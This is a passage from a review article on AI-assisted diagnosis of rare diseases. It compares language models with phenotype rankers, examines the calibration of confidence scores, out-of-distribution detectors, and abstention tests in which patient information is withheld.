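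The models behind RareLens disagreed widely about first-visit diagnoses. Together they proposed an average of 26.7 different diseases per patient, and the top-five lists of any two models typically shared only one or two diseases. RareLens learns which models to rely on for which patients. It ranked the right diagnosis first in 15.3% of the cases that at least ten of the individual models got wrong.

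Of 1,287 new cases, 371 were rare diseases, and RareLens flagged 78.4% of those. The 23 participating physicians flagged 36.9% unaided and 56.9% after seeing its output. After the first diagnosis step, RareLens was still correct on 52.3% of the rare cases, compared with 32.4% for assisted physicians and 7.0% for unaided ones. These were also past cases, so the study doesn't show whether patients would get a diagnosis sooner.

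### Accuracy by prevalence

Jiang and colleagues (August 2026) separated the ultra-rare diseases from the rest. They randomly drew 2,000 of the 10,374 cases in a newer version of Phenopacket Store, and 939 of the 2,000 patients had an ultra-rare disease. Each language model received the HPO terms recorded as present and returned five diagnoses, each with a stated confidence.

The researchers also built a simple phenotype ranker. It adds up the findings that a patient shares with each disease profile, giving more weight to findings that occur in few diseases.

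| System | Recall@1, at least 1 in 100,000 | Recall@1, ultra-rare |
|---|---|---|
| Eight small open models | 7.2–40.6% | 0.7–4.6% |
| Five medical models | 35.6–46.9% | 3.6–7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.5% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reasoning off | 48.2% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reasoning on | 49.5% | 22.4% |
| Jiang and colleagues' phenotype ranker | 31.4% | 25.6% |
| Exomiser without DNA data | 21.2% | 13.3% |

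A hospital could run the small models on its own computers. One of them, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, scored 45.8% on diseases that affect 1 to 9 people in 100,000, 18.2% on those that affect 1 to 9 in a million, and 0.4% on anything rarer.

Two of the rows need qualification. Exomiser scores lower here than in Reese and colleagues' test partly because it ranks genes instead of diseases. DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning returned answers for only 849 of the 939 ultra-rare patients, and the missing cases were harder. In the cases that both the reasoning and non-reasoning versions answered, reasoning added 1.9 percentage points.

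The drop from the first column to the second also depends on whether each case or each disease counts equally. Neurofibromatosis type 1, a well-known disorder, accounts for about a third of the cases in the more common group. If each disease counts equally, the small models' accuracy in that group is about 10% instead of about 40%, while their accuracy on ultra-rare diseases stays below 5%.

It is unclear whether prevalence itself causes the drop, because less has been written about rarer diseases and a language model therefore has less to learn from. Jiang and colleagues compared diseases with the same number of cases in Phenopacket Store, and 95% of the drop remained. But the number of cases is only a rough stand-in for how often a disease appears in training data. They also cite the RareArena benchmark, in which accuracy followed the number of publications about a disease, not its prevalence.

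Language models may also contain more information about rare diseases than their diagnoses suggest. *A systematic assessment of large language models' knowledge of rare diseases* (2025) tested six models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.7, by having them list the typical findings of 10,892 diseases. The lists often differed from the curated profiles, yet LIRICAL ranked diseases for 8,000 solved cases almost as well with the lists as with the profiles. The models' diagnostic errors may therefore come partly from how they compare a patient's findings with thousands of candidate diseases.

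The two kinds of system solve partly different cases, so combining them could improve results. DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning and the phenotype ranker would together reach 39.2% on ultra-rare patients if the right system were always chosen for each patient. Jiang and colleagues trained a program to make that choice, but it reached only 25.7%, compared with 25.4% for the ranker alone on the same patients.

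### Confidence on ultra-rare diseases

The small models were badly overconfident. Qwen2.5-VL-32B had an expected calibration error of 0.42 on the more common diseases and 0.73 on the ultra-rare ones. Only about 4% of its diagnoses for the ultra-rare diseases were right, so its stated confidence in them must have averaged roughly 75–80%.

The same model's stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones well, with an AUROC of 0.905 on ultra-rare diseases. But it had so few right answers that most of its confident ones were still wrong. Among the 16% of patients for whom it stated the highest confidence, 16% of the diagnoses were right. Llama-3.1-8B stated the same confidence for nearly every patient. The smallest group that a confidence cutoff could select contained 92% of the patients, and 5% of those diagnoses were right.

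Stated confidence was much more useful in the newer and larger models. Among the 10% of ultra-rare disease patients for whom each model was most confident, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was correct for about 69% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning for about 79%. Ties were broken in the models' favour, so the real figures would be somewhat lower.

### Why the gap between two scores can work better

Phenotype rankers give every disease a score but don't output a confidence. To decide when to trust the first diagnosis, Jiang and colleagues tried using the gap between the first and second scores instead of the more obvious measure, the first score alone. The invented patients below show why the gap can help.

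| | Findings recorded | First disease's score | Second disease's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 20 | 60 | 59 | 1 |
| Patient B | 6 | 25 | 12 | 13 |
| Patient C | 20 | 22 | 10 | 12 |

Patient A has the highest top score, largely because a long list of findings creates more chances for every disease to match. But two diseases fit almost equally well, so the top-ranked one could easily be wrong. Patient B's top-ranked disease has a lower score but a much clearer lead over the second.

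One can write the score of disease d for a patient as

score(d) = b + r(d)

where b is the part that all diseases share for that patient and r(d) is the part specific to the disease. The top score is b + r₁, but the gap is (b + r₁) − (b + r₂) = r₁ − r₂, so b cancels out.

The difference was large for Exomiser. If it answers only for the tenth of ultra-rare patients with the largest gaps, its selective accuracy is 29.0%, compared with 13.3% for all ultra-rare patients. The 95% confidence interval for the 29.0% is wide, from 17.7% to 42.7%. Exomiser's top score doesn't identify a unique top tenth, because 228 of the 939 patients tie for the highest value. Depending on how one breaks the tie, 0% to 4.3% of the selected diagnoses are correct. Selecting by the p-value Exomiser supplies for each result gives an accuracy of 7.5%.

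At the same answer rate, the researchers' own ranker had a selective accuracy of 45.8% with the top score and 81.0% with the gap. The number of findings and similar features of the record explained 92% of the variation in its top score. Subtracting an estimate of the shared part from the top score raised selective accuracy to 80.3%. This supports the researchers' explanation, although they chose the best setting for the subtraction after seeing the results.

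The gap between the top two scores can also be worse than the top score alone at separating right from wrong first answers. LIRICAL produces both likelihood ratios and probabilities, which rank the diseases identically. The gap in likelihood ratios did slightly better than the top likelihood ratio, with an AUROC 0.056 higher, but the gap in probabilities did much worse than the top probability, with an AUROC 0.281 lower. The probability of the first disease was close to 100% in about 80% of cases, and in 28% of cases the first two probabilities were so close that the computed gap was zero.

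### When no candidate fits

Patient C has as many findings as patient A, but the best match scores only 22, so the patient may have a disorder that is missing from the database. The gap of 12 doesn't reveal this, because it measures only how much better one poor match is than another. The evidence is in the shared part b, which the subtraction removes. Comparing the top score with the average of the other candidates also removes b, as does any other comparison in which the weights add up to zero.

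Jiang and colleagues couldn't test how well missing diagnoses can be detected on their patients, because the right diagnosis was always among the candidates. Instead, they used a search engine for scientific abstracts and deleted a random quarter of the abstracts, which left 24% of queries with no relevant one. The gap predicted whether the first result was right better than the top score did (AUROC 0.833 against 0.753), but was worse at predicting whether any relevant abstract remained (0.680 against 0.717). It was also worse at detecting missing entries when a program matched disease names in medical texts to a standard vocabulary (0.787 against 0.841).

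A clinic therefore probably needs two different signals to judge whether the first diagnosis is right and whether the database contains the right one. The top score is a good signal of whether the database contains the right diagnosis only if a score of 22 means much the same for every patient. Another matching program's scores depended heavily on the wording of the name, so the researchers first had to correct for that wording.

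### Why the choice needs solved cases

Jiang and colleagues use a simple example to prove that a hospital cannot tell from its software's scores alone whether the gap or the top score works better. Suppose that in hospitals X and Y, the top scores and the gaps are each spread evenly between 0 and 1 and are unrelated to each other. The first diagnosis is right whenever the gap is above 0.5 in hospital X, and whenever the top score is above 0.5 in hospital Y.

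The software produces the same pattern of scores in the two hospitals and is right half the time in both. If it answers only the half of cases with the largest gaps, its selective accuracy is 100% in hospital X and 50% in hospital Y. If it answers only the half with the highest top scores, its selective accuracy is 50% in hospital X and 100% in hospital Y. A hospital can find out which situation it is in only by testing the software on patients with confirmed diagnoses.

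### Who gets an endorsed answer, and what the errors do

Jiang and colleagues suggest that a ranker should always show its full list but endorse the first diagnosis only when the gap is large. They applied one threshold to all 2,000 patients, which endorsed 200 diagnoses. Of these, 142 were right and 58 (29%) were wrong. A confident wrong diagnosis can lead to needless tests, genetic testing of relatives and misguided counselling.

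In 15 of the 58 cases, the wrong diagnosis was less harmful because it would probably have led to a genetic test that finds the right one. For example, the ranker proposed a form of polydactyly (extra fingers and toes) for a patient with Greig cephalopolysyndactyly, which involves the same gene. In 41 cases the wrong diagnosis was unrelated to the right one, and the other two could not be graded.

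The paper's ethics statement is more reassuring than these figures justify. It says that most of the errors point to the right work-up and that 73% of them point to the right gene. But only four of the 58 errors share a gene with the true disease. Adding those four to the 142 right answers gives 146 of 200, or 73%, so the figure seems to describe all 200 endorsed diagnoses.

Even a near miss can harm a family. In seven of the 15 near misses, the ranker's output mixed up a dominant disease and a recessive one. For example, one patient had the recessive form of Robinow syndrome, which affects the skeleton and face, and the ranker returned a dominant form. Parents who each carry one faulty copy of a recessive gene have a 1 in 4 chance of an affected child in every pregnancy, while a person with a dominant disease has a 1 in 2 chance of passing it on. The right test would still be ordered, but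 until its result came back, the family could be told the wrong risk and the wrong relatives might be tested.

The ranker endorsed a diagnosis for 24.6% of patients with more than 15 recorded findings, but for none of the 217 patients with one or two. Its first diagnosis was right for 19.4% of those 217, not much below the 24.0% for patients with eight to 11 findings. For about 42 of the 217, therefore, the ranker's first diagnosis was right but it could not endorse it. The man with burning feet and protein in his urine would be among the patients with one or two findings, as would many patients at a first visit.

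This happens because gaps tend to grow with the number of findings. The best correction Jiang and colleagues found reduced selective accuracy on ultra-rare diseases from 81.0% to 70.7%. A hospital would have to decide whether fairer access is worth more errors.

### How solved cases can flatter the software

Authors write up published cases after the diagnosis, so their lists of findings are usually longer and more precise than those a doctor would have at a first visit. Jiang and colleagues imitated a first visit by removing the most informative findings from each record, which is close to a worst case. The results are for ultra-rare diseases.

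| Findings removed | None | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phenotype ranker, Recall@1 | 25.6% | 16.6% | 13.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reasoning off, Recall@1 | 18.6% | 5.6% | 4.5% |
| Phenotype ranker, selective accuracy at a 10% answer rate | 82.8% | 62.4% | 39.8% |

A threshold that looks safe on complete records could therefore be unsafe on sparse ones. Tests can instead measure how early in a patient's history the software would have found the diagnosis. Ronicke, Hirsch and colleagues (2019), in *Can a decision support system accelerate rare disease diagnosis?*, did this for 93 solved cases with Ada DX, a prototype from Ada Health, where some of the researchers worked. In 50 cases the software listed the right disease in its top five before the doctors had made the diagnosis, and in 35 it ranked that disease first.

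Another problem is that the disease profiles may come from the test patients themselves. For 61% of the ultra-rare cases, the publication that described the patient was also a source for the disease's profile. Without correction, the phenotype ranker's Recall@1 on ultra-rare diseases was 49.4%. It fell to 25.6% when the researchers deleted profile findings supported only by the patient's own publication, and to 5.2% when they deleted every finding that publication supported. The first correction is probably too lenient, because a single curator account created 98.7% of the records and also wrote many of the profiles. The second is probably too strict, because it deletes findings that other publications confirm.

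Results on patients from elsewhere suggest that the higher figure is closer to the truth. The same ranker got 23.0% right on 243 ultra-rare cases from three collections by unrelated groups. But it got none of the 27 cases right in one collection and 54% of the 39 in another, so a hospital can't assume its own result would be near the average.

The same overlap may have inflated Exomiser's 35.5% in Reese and colleagues' test, which used cases from the same source. Language models may have been trained on the case reports, which would inflate their scores too. It is hard to say which bias is larger. Jiang and colleagues looked separately at 2,441 ultra-rare cases in which the patient's own publication supported none of the matching findings. On these cases, the phenotype ranker scored 9.7% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning scored 19.3%, although the ranker scored higher in the full test. These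 diseases also had much shorter profiles, which puts a ranker at a disadvantage. Phenotype rankers clearly beat most of the small language models on ultra-rare diseases, but it is uncertain whether they beat the large ones.

The newest language models in these tests are GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4. Stronger models were available by late 2026, so the figures probably understate what language models can now do. Testing the stronger models on the same published cases would not show how much better they are, because newer models are more likely to have seen those cases in training.

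## Comparisons of confidence scores and detectors of unfamiliar disease

In the tests on solved cases, the language models stated their confidence as part of their answers. Developers can also derive a score from the probabilities a model assigns to words, from repeated answers to the same question, or from several models at once. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 ways of scoring confidence on three sets of cases and found that none was consistently best. Some methods based on stated confidence did best on simulated patients and real consultations, but they did markedly worse than the other kinds on exam questions.

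### Word probabilities

A language model writes an answer piece by piece and calculates a probability for every possible next piece. Suppose it writes "Fabry disease" as "Fab" (50%), "ry" (99%) and "disease" (98%). Multiplying the three probabilities gives 49%. Two of the methods that Ren and colleagues tested give much higher scores. One averages the probabilities (82%) and the other takes the highest (99%). Once the model has written "Fab", the rest of the name is nearly certain, so the later pieces raise both of these scores without adding any information about the patient.

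Even the 49% is the probability of one wording. The model could also have written "Anderson-Fabry disease", which means the same thing but has its own probability.

Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, avoided the problem of names by asking yes-or-no questions. They converted the vital signs and laboratory results of 660 hospital patients into text and asked two language models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-70B, whether each patient had sepsis, an arrhythmia (an abnormal heart rhythm) or heart failure. They measured word probability by comparing the model's probabilities for the letters "A" (yes) and "B" (no), and stated confidence by asking the model how likely the diagnosis was.

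Both scores performed about the same as guessing, with a mean AUROC of 0.499 for word probabilities and 0.509 for stated confidence. The word probabilities always fell between 32.3% and 33.7%, which accounts for most of their calibration error.

| | Sepsis | Arrhythmia | Heart failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the diagnosis | 43% | 16% | 11% |
| ECE if every patient gets 33% | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
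| ECE, Mistral's word probability | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| ECE, Mistral's stated confidence | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| ECE, conventional classifier | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

Gao and colleagues warn that both scores got worse for less common diagnoses. Word probabilities got worse because they stayed at 33%, which is further from 11% than from 43%. For a disease that affects 1 person in 50,000, nearly all of the 33% would be error.

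Stated confidence was also unstable. When the researchers added the patient's sex to the description, Llama's ECE for heart failure fell from 0.77 to 0.01. Llama may have switched to stating a low probability for almost everyone, which would be well calibrated but useless for telling patients apart.

The models did contain relevant information. Gao and colleagues trained a conventional classifier on the numbers in Mistral's last layer, and its AUROC for sepsis was 0.711, close to that of the same kind of classifier trained on the original measurements. But the training required patients with known diagnoses, who are scarce for a rare disease. The two language models also date from 2023 and 2024, and stated confidence was far more useful in the newer, larger models that Jiang and colleagues tested on ultra-rare cases.

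### Training a model to state its confidence

In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to state more accurate confidence figures when answering multiple-choice questions about medical images. A model first answers each question ten times. If seven answers are right, its target confidence is 70%, and the training penalises the squared difference between the stated figure and the target.

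The model also answers with the image blacked out and with different wrong options. If blacking out the image lowers its accuracy on a question from 70% to 30%, its confidence should also fall by 40 points. A further penalty pulls its stated confidence towards 50%, because the model otherwise tended to give extreme values.

The results for one of the models, MedGemma-4B, depended heavily on the question set.

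| Question set | Accuracy after training | ECE before and after | AUROC before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA (source of the training questions) | 80.5% | 0.146, 0.184 | 0.628, 0.926 |
| PMC-VQA | 46.3% | 0.445, 0.097 | 0.533, 0.640 |
| MedXpertQA | 23.4% | 0.656, 0.184 | 0.486, 0.514 |

ECE alone would be misleading here. On the first set, it rose slightly although the model became far better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. A rival method, SteerConf, had a much lower ECE of 0.050 on that set but an AUROC of only 0.693, because its confidence scores stayed close to the average accuracy. On the hardest set, training cut the ECE by more than two thirds, but the confidence scores were still no better than guessing at identifying the right answers.

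Senoglu and colleagues conclude that accuracy of about 20% leaves too little signal for any method based on stated confidence. That conclusion is probably too general, because one of Jiang and colleagues' small models separated its right answers from its wrong ones well on ultra-rare diseases, even though its accuracy was only about 4%.

### Agreement among repeated answers

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. If seven of ten answers are "Fabry disease", the agreement score is 70%. The software has to count "Anderson-Fabry disease" as the same answer, which some methods do by grouping answers with similar meanings.

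Agreement between repeated answers measures how stable an answer is, so it can't detect an error that the model makes every time. Hossain and colleagues tested the small language model Qwen2.5-7B on questions about medical research papers. Its agreement score had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.445, because the repeated answers often agreed on the wrong one. The rate of confident errors on high-severity questions was 36%. With the model's stated confidence, the ECE was 0.167 and the rate of confident errors on those questions was 11%.

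One can also vary the instructions between answers. Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues (2026) did this in *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care*, using clinic notes on Ugandan children with epilepsy to predict which combination of ten drugs the doctor had prescribed. Language models often erred by following Western prescribing habits, so the researchers had a model write itself corrective instructions from the records of 50 patients, in 15 rounds. They kept the five most successful sets and ran each new case once with each.

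Each set of instructions produces three suggestions. A suggestion earns 0.85 points for first place, 0.11 for second and 0.04 for third, and its score is the weighted average of its points across the five sets. If the sets have equal weight and a drug ranks first in four and second in the fifth, it scores (4 × 0.85 + 0.11) / 5, or 0.70. Even a drug that ranks first in all five scores only 0.85, so the score is better for ranking cases than for estimating a probability.

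The model's first suggestion matched the doctor's prescription in 70% of cases in one group of patients and 75% in a second group that the researchers had not used for training. Precision rose with the confidence score, reaching 95% for the highest-scoring half of cases and 99% for the top quarter. Lower-scoring cases would go to a specialist. These figures measure agreement with the doctor who treated the child, and nobody checked whether the prescription was the best one. The task is also very different from diagnosing a rare disease, because the model chooses among ten familiar drugs and the right answer is always one of them.

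Ren and colleagues proposed a score that depends less on the model's own consistency. Their system, MedConf, looks up the typical findings of the proposed diagnosis, sorts them into those the patient has, those that contradict the record and those that are missing from it, and combines the three groups into one weighted score. On simulated patients, its AUROC was on average 0.129 higher than those of the 27 other methods. It suits incomplete records because a missing finding lowers the score and the doctor can see which one it was. However, there may be few typical findings to look up for a disorder known in three families.

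### Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately for the same task. The average of their probabilities is one confidence score, and the spread of those probabilities is another. The probabilities below, from five hypothetical networks, show what each score can miss.

| Patient | Probabilities of Fabry disease | Average | Spread (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
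| Typical Fabry disease | 90%, 90%, 90%, 90%, 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Findings that fit two illnesses equally | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Unfamiliar disorder, networks disagree | 10%, 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% | 50% | 28 points |
| Unfamiliar disorder, networks agree | 90%, 90%, 90%, 90%, 90% | 90% | 0 |

The spread reflects epistemic uncertainty, so it is zero for the second patient even though the odds of the diagnosis are 50–50. The average flags the second and third patients as uncertain. Neither score distinguishes the fourth patient from the first.

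Monte Carlo dropout is a lower-memory substitute for an ensemble. Dropout means switching off random parts of a network during training, so that it doesn't depend too much on any one part. Monte Carlo dropout continues to do this after training and runs each case several times, which gives slightly different probabilities each time. Hossain and colleagues used 15 runs. Their method needed 0.43 GB of memory, compared with 2.85 GB for an ensemble of five networks. However, all the runs come from one trained network, so they are likely to share its errors.

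Methods that need more computation don't reliably do better. *Beyond Accuracy*, a comparison on more than 242,000 retinal photographs, tested three models on three common eye diseases. In all nine combinations of model and disease, the spread of an ensemble's predictions ranked cases less well than the top probability from a single network. At an error rate of 5%, one model could answer 43.7% of glaucoma cases using the top probability, but only 17.5% using the ensemble's spread.

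Another method did best on those glaucoma cases, raising the share of answered cases to 60.8%. It runs the model on 20 slightly altered copies of each photograph, for example flipped or cropped, and measures how much the results vary. For diabetic eye disease, it did worse than the top probability, and no method let the model answer more than 6.0% of cases at that error rate.

The ensembles in this comparison were at a disadvantage because their five networks shared everything except the final layer. Hossain and colleagues trained their networks more independently, and their ensembles were better at ranking right answers above wrong ones than any other method they compared. Neither study tested its methods on a disease that was absent from the training data.

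### Correcting the scores with temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides a classifier's raw score z for each diagnosis by a constant T before converting the scores into probabilities:

probability of diagnosis i = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose the raw scores are 4, 2 and 1.

| | Fabry disease | Diabetes | Amyloidosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 (no correction) | 84% | 11% | 4% |
| T = 2 | 63% | 23% | 14% |

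Developers choose T on solved cases kept out of training, usually by taking the value that gives the true diagnoses the highest probabilities overall. An overconfident model needs a T above 1. T is a single number, so a few hundred cases can be enough to estimate it, but it can't correct a model that is overconfident about some diseases and underconfident about others. It also doesn't change the order of a patient's diagnoses.

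Hossain and colleagues' system, MedBayes-Lite, combines temperature scaling with Monte Carlo dropout and abstains when its confidence is below a cutoff. They tested its parts separately on 3,683 four-option medical exam questions. These are the results for one model, PubMedBERT, with a cutoff of 0.7.

| Method | ECE | Answer rate | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.255 | 54.1% | 57.1% |
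| Temperature scaling | 0.081 | 21.7% | 72.1% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.087 | 20.0% | 72.3% |
| Both (MedBayes-Lite) | 0.023 | 10.0% | 81.8% |

Out of 1,000 questions, the uncorrected model would answer 541 and get 232 of them wrong. MedBayes-Lite would answer 100 and get 18 wrong. Most of the drop in errors comes from answering fewer questions. Since the method doesn't get better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones, a hospital could probably have got similar accuracy by raising the cutoff on the uncorrected scores until only 10% of questions passed. The advantage of calibrated scores is that a cutoff of 0.7 excludes answers with less than roughly a 70% chance of being correct.

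MedBayes-Lite's apparent advantage was largest on unfamiliar questions, when models trained on one exam were tested on another. It reduced the share of high-severity questions with confident errors from about 21% to almost zero. For BioBERT, one of the two models, it did so by answering only 0.2% of the questions, and just 14.3% of those answers were right, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing among four options.

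Hossain and colleagues also altered the questions. Confidence fell by about 5 percentage points when they added irrelevant details and by 3 when they added contradictory findings. Confidence barely changed when they corrupted the laboratory values or vital signs, so a mistyped potassium level would probably not lower the software's confidence much.

### Aletheia's ranks and severity labels

Developers can hide a system's probabilities from users if they are unreliable. *Aletheia* (Walusimbi, Oguti and colleagues, 2026) describes a diagnostic program that does this. The program runs offline on ordinary laptops in Ugandan clinics and uses a small language model with extra training on 50 conditions. Its ECE was 0.275, and its calibration was worst for critical conditions, where a wrong probability could do the most harm.

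Aletheia therefore lists diagnoses in order, each with a bar and a severity label instead of a percentage. It first outputs mainly follow-up questions, then recommends tests, and offers a likely diagnosis only after the clinician enters the results. For questions about drug doses, a separate program checks the clinician's text for certain combinations of words and rejects the question if it finds any. This happens before the model starts, so it doesn't depend on the model's confidence.

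Removing the percentage prevents a doctor from taking "90%" literally. But the length of each bar is proportional to the same unreliable number, so a long bar may be just as persuasive. Walusimbi and colleagues don't report testing how clinicians interpret the bars.

The 0.275 is very uncertain because the evaluation used only ten cases, which were drawn from the same templates as most of the training data. Even a perfectly calibrated system that gave each of ten diagnoses an 80% probability would have an average ECE of about 0.10 by chance.

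### Detecting a disease that was absent from training

All these scores can be high for a disease that is absent from the model's training data. Out-of-distribution detection instead measures how much a case differs from that data. There are three common approaches.

- **A low top probability.** The software flags a case if no diagnosis gets a high probability. This assumes that classifiers are less confident about unfamiliar cases, and often they aren't.
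- **Distance from the training cases.** The software takes the numbers from an inner layer of the network and measures how far the new case lies from the training cases of each known disease, relative to how much those cases vary. If a feature averages 10 in a known disease with a standard deviation of 2, a value of 18 is four standard deviations away.
- **Outlier exposure.** Developers train the model on examples of other things as well, labelled "none of these", in the hope that it will also recognise unfamiliar cases of other kinds.

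*Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Roy, Ren and colleagues, 2021), an early medical example from Google, used 14,427 cases of skin disease photographed with ordinary digital cameras. The 26 most common conditions had at least 100 cases each, and another 199 had fewer, some only one.

The researchers divided the 199 rare conditions into three groups, for training, tuning and testing, so that every rare condition in the test was new to the model. They gave each rare training condition its own "unfamiliar" label and also trained the model to separate common conditions from rare ones as a whole. The resulting model detected new conditions better than earlier methods that used outlier exposure.

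The test was harder than most earlier ones. A detector can easily reject a blurred photograph or a picture of something other than skin, but a photograph of an unfamiliar rash on a well-lit arm looks nearly the same as the training photographs. The model may have learned to tell the common conditions apart without using the few details that distinguish the rash.

### Uncommon findings in stomach and colon biopsies

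*AI-based Anomaly Detection for Clinical-Grade Histopathological Diagnostics* (Dippel, Prenißl and colleagues, 2024) applied outlier exposure to tissue samples from the stomach and colon. Ten common findings account for about 90% of such samples. The other 10% in the study's data covered 56 diseases, including many cancers. These diseases are uncommon among biopsies, but not all of them are rare by the European definition.

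The detector never saw any of the 56 in training. It works as follows:

1. The software cuts the image of each slide into small squares.
2. A network learns to tell squares with common findings from squares of other tissue, such as kidney, liver or prostate.
3. For a new slide, the network gives each square a probability of being "other".
4. The slide's score is the average of the highest-scoring 10% of its squares.

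The detector separated uncommon from common findings with an AUROC of 0.950 for the stomach and 0.910 for the colon. On slides from a Munich hospital that used a different scanner, the AUROCs were 0.945 and 0.859. Very different kinds of malignant tumour scored high, which is reassuring because missing a cancer is the most serious error. The detector doesn't name the disease, so a pathologist still has to make the diagnosis.

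Three conditions in the colon were hard to detect:

- **Intestinal spirochaetosis**, an infection that appears as a thin, fuzzy line of bacteria on the surface of the tissue.
- **Pseudomelanosis coli**, a harmless brown discolouration.
- **Collagenous or lymphocytic colitis**, forms of inflammation that cause very subtle changes.

Pathologists find these difficult too, and usually need special stains to see the first and the last. The stain on the test slides may not have shown enough for any detector to detect them. Some other diseases rearrange the tissue over an area larger than one square, so no single square looks abnormal.

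The averaging step could also hide very small abnormalities. If 1% of a slide's squares score 0.9 and the rest score 0.1, the top 10% average 0.18, not far above the 0.1 of a normal slide. If 10% of the squares scored 0.9, the average would be 0.9.

These few conditions greatly reduce the time the detector could save. With a cutoff low enough to catch every uncommon finding, the software could clear 36.2% of stomach cases but only 4.2% of colon cases. If it is allowed to miss spirochaetosis and pseudomelanosis, the colon figure rises to 22.3%. In LMU's press release *AI in medicine*, one of the researchers says that AI could automatically diagnose around a quarter to a third of cases. For the colon, that holds only if missing those two conditions is acceptable.

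Dippel and colleagues overstate their case when they write that this could happen without the risk of missing a less frequent disease. They seem to have set the cutoff on the same slides they used to measure the result. Even if they had chosen the cutoff in advance, catching all 200 of their uncommon cases would be compatible with missing up to 1.5% of such cases in future.

### How much carries over to rare diseases

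Most of the calibration results come from common diseases or exam questions, and a correction that works for those can fail on rare diseases. Suppose a model reports 90% confidence in its first diagnosis for every patient. It is right for 70% of patients with more common diseases and for 5% of those with ultra-rare ones, who make up 2% of the total. Overall accuracy is 68.7%, so temperature scaling would lower the confidence to about 69% for everyone. That is close to the actual accuracy for the more common diseases but 64 points too high for the ultra-rare ones.

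Even 20 patients with the same proposed disease are too few to check the confidence scores for that disease. If 18 of them have it, the true accuracy could be anywhere from 68% to 99%.

Detectors of unfamiliar disease are easier to check, because researchers can pool many rare conditions, as Roy and colleagues did. A developer with cases of 500 rare diseases could leave 100 diseases out of training and measure how many patients with those 100 the detector flags. The result would be an average, so it could hide conditions that the detector always misses, like spirochaetosis in the colon.

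Results from images may not carry over to patient records. A biopsy slide shows the tissue whether or not anyone suspected the disease, but a record contains only what someone looked for and wrote down. If the man with burning feet and protein in his urine has a disorder absent from the model's training data, his record looks like that of many people with diabetes. No detector could flag it as unfamiliar until somebody recorded a finding that doesn't fit diabetes.

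## Experiments that withhold patient information from the model

When a finding is missing from a hospital record, researchers usually can't tell what it would have been. They can instead delete a known finding from a complete case and see how the model's response changes. For example, a good model should suggest Fabry disease for a man with burning feet, protein in his urine, reduced sweating and dark-red spots on his skin. If the researchers delete the sweating and the spots, the model should give the diagnosis with less confidence, withhold it or request more information about his skin. If it still answers "Fabry disease" with the same confidence, the answer may be a guess, or the case may have been in its training data.

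### Deleting the most important fact

*Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) introduces MedAbstain, a test built from about 2,000 multiple-choice medical exam questions. GPT-4.1-mini picked out the most informative fact in each question and rewrote the question without it. Each question has four versions, with or without that fact and with or without an extra option to abstain.

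For 49 of the questions with the fact deleted, human annotators judged whether a clinician would abstain. The researchers compared these judgments with the answers of Qwen models.

| | Abstention warranted | Abstention not warranted |
|---|---|---|
| Model abstained | 5 | 2 |
| Model answered | 33 | 9 |

Five of the seven abstentions were warranted (71% precision), but the models abstained on only five of the 38 questions where they should have (13% recall).

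Machcha and colleagues take the 71% precision to mean that the models rarely abstain unnecessarily. However, abstention was warranted for 38 of the 49 questions, so a model that abstained at random would have a precision of about 78%. The models abstained on 18% of the questions they should have answered and 13% of the questions on which they should have abstained. Seven abstentions are too few to show a real difference between these rates, but they provide no evidence that the models abstained because information was missing.

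The instructions may have discouraged abstention, because they stated that one option was correct and asked for the model's "best effort" to select it. Across all the models tested, adding the option to abstain lengthened prediction sets much more than deleting the key fact did. Part of that increase may have occurred only because an extra option leaves room for a longer set. Larger models were not consistently better at abstaining, and Qwen models abstained slightly less often with reasoning mode on.

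### Deleting the right answer

In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) replaced the right answer with "None of the above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance", and left the patient's findings unchanged. This imitates a disease that is missing from the software's list. They tested 17 models on three sets of questions. The hardest set, from the *JAMA* family of medical journals, describes real patients and asks what the doctor should do next.

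With three wrong options and one way to abstain, a model choosing at random would abstain 25% of the time. On the *JAMA* cases, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the above" about 50% of the time, "I don't know" 25% of the time and "I need assistance" 20% of the time. Abstaining was the right response in all three versions, so the wording alone halved its abstention rate.

The researchers also offered "None of the above" and "I don't know" together as answer options. On average, the models chose "I don't know" for 5% to 9% of questions and a wrong answer for 52% to 71%, depending on the question set. GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" less than 1% of the time.

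Guo and colleagues call the gap between a model's accuracy and its abstention rate the "humility deficit", and report that it generally widens as models get larger. A larger model can do better on both measures and still have a wider gap. For example, a small model with 30% accuracy and a 15% abstention rate would have a gap of 15 points, while a large one with 85% accuracy and a 50% abstention rate would have a gap of 35 points.

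Some of the wrong choices may also have been reasonable. When a question asks what to do next, the second-best option can be better than doing nothing, and the researchers didn't measure how close the wrong options were to the right one.

### Revealing a case in stages

Some experiments reveal the full case gradually, in the order a doctor would learn it. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The questions started with the initial differential diagnosis and moved on to tests, the final diagnosis and treatment.

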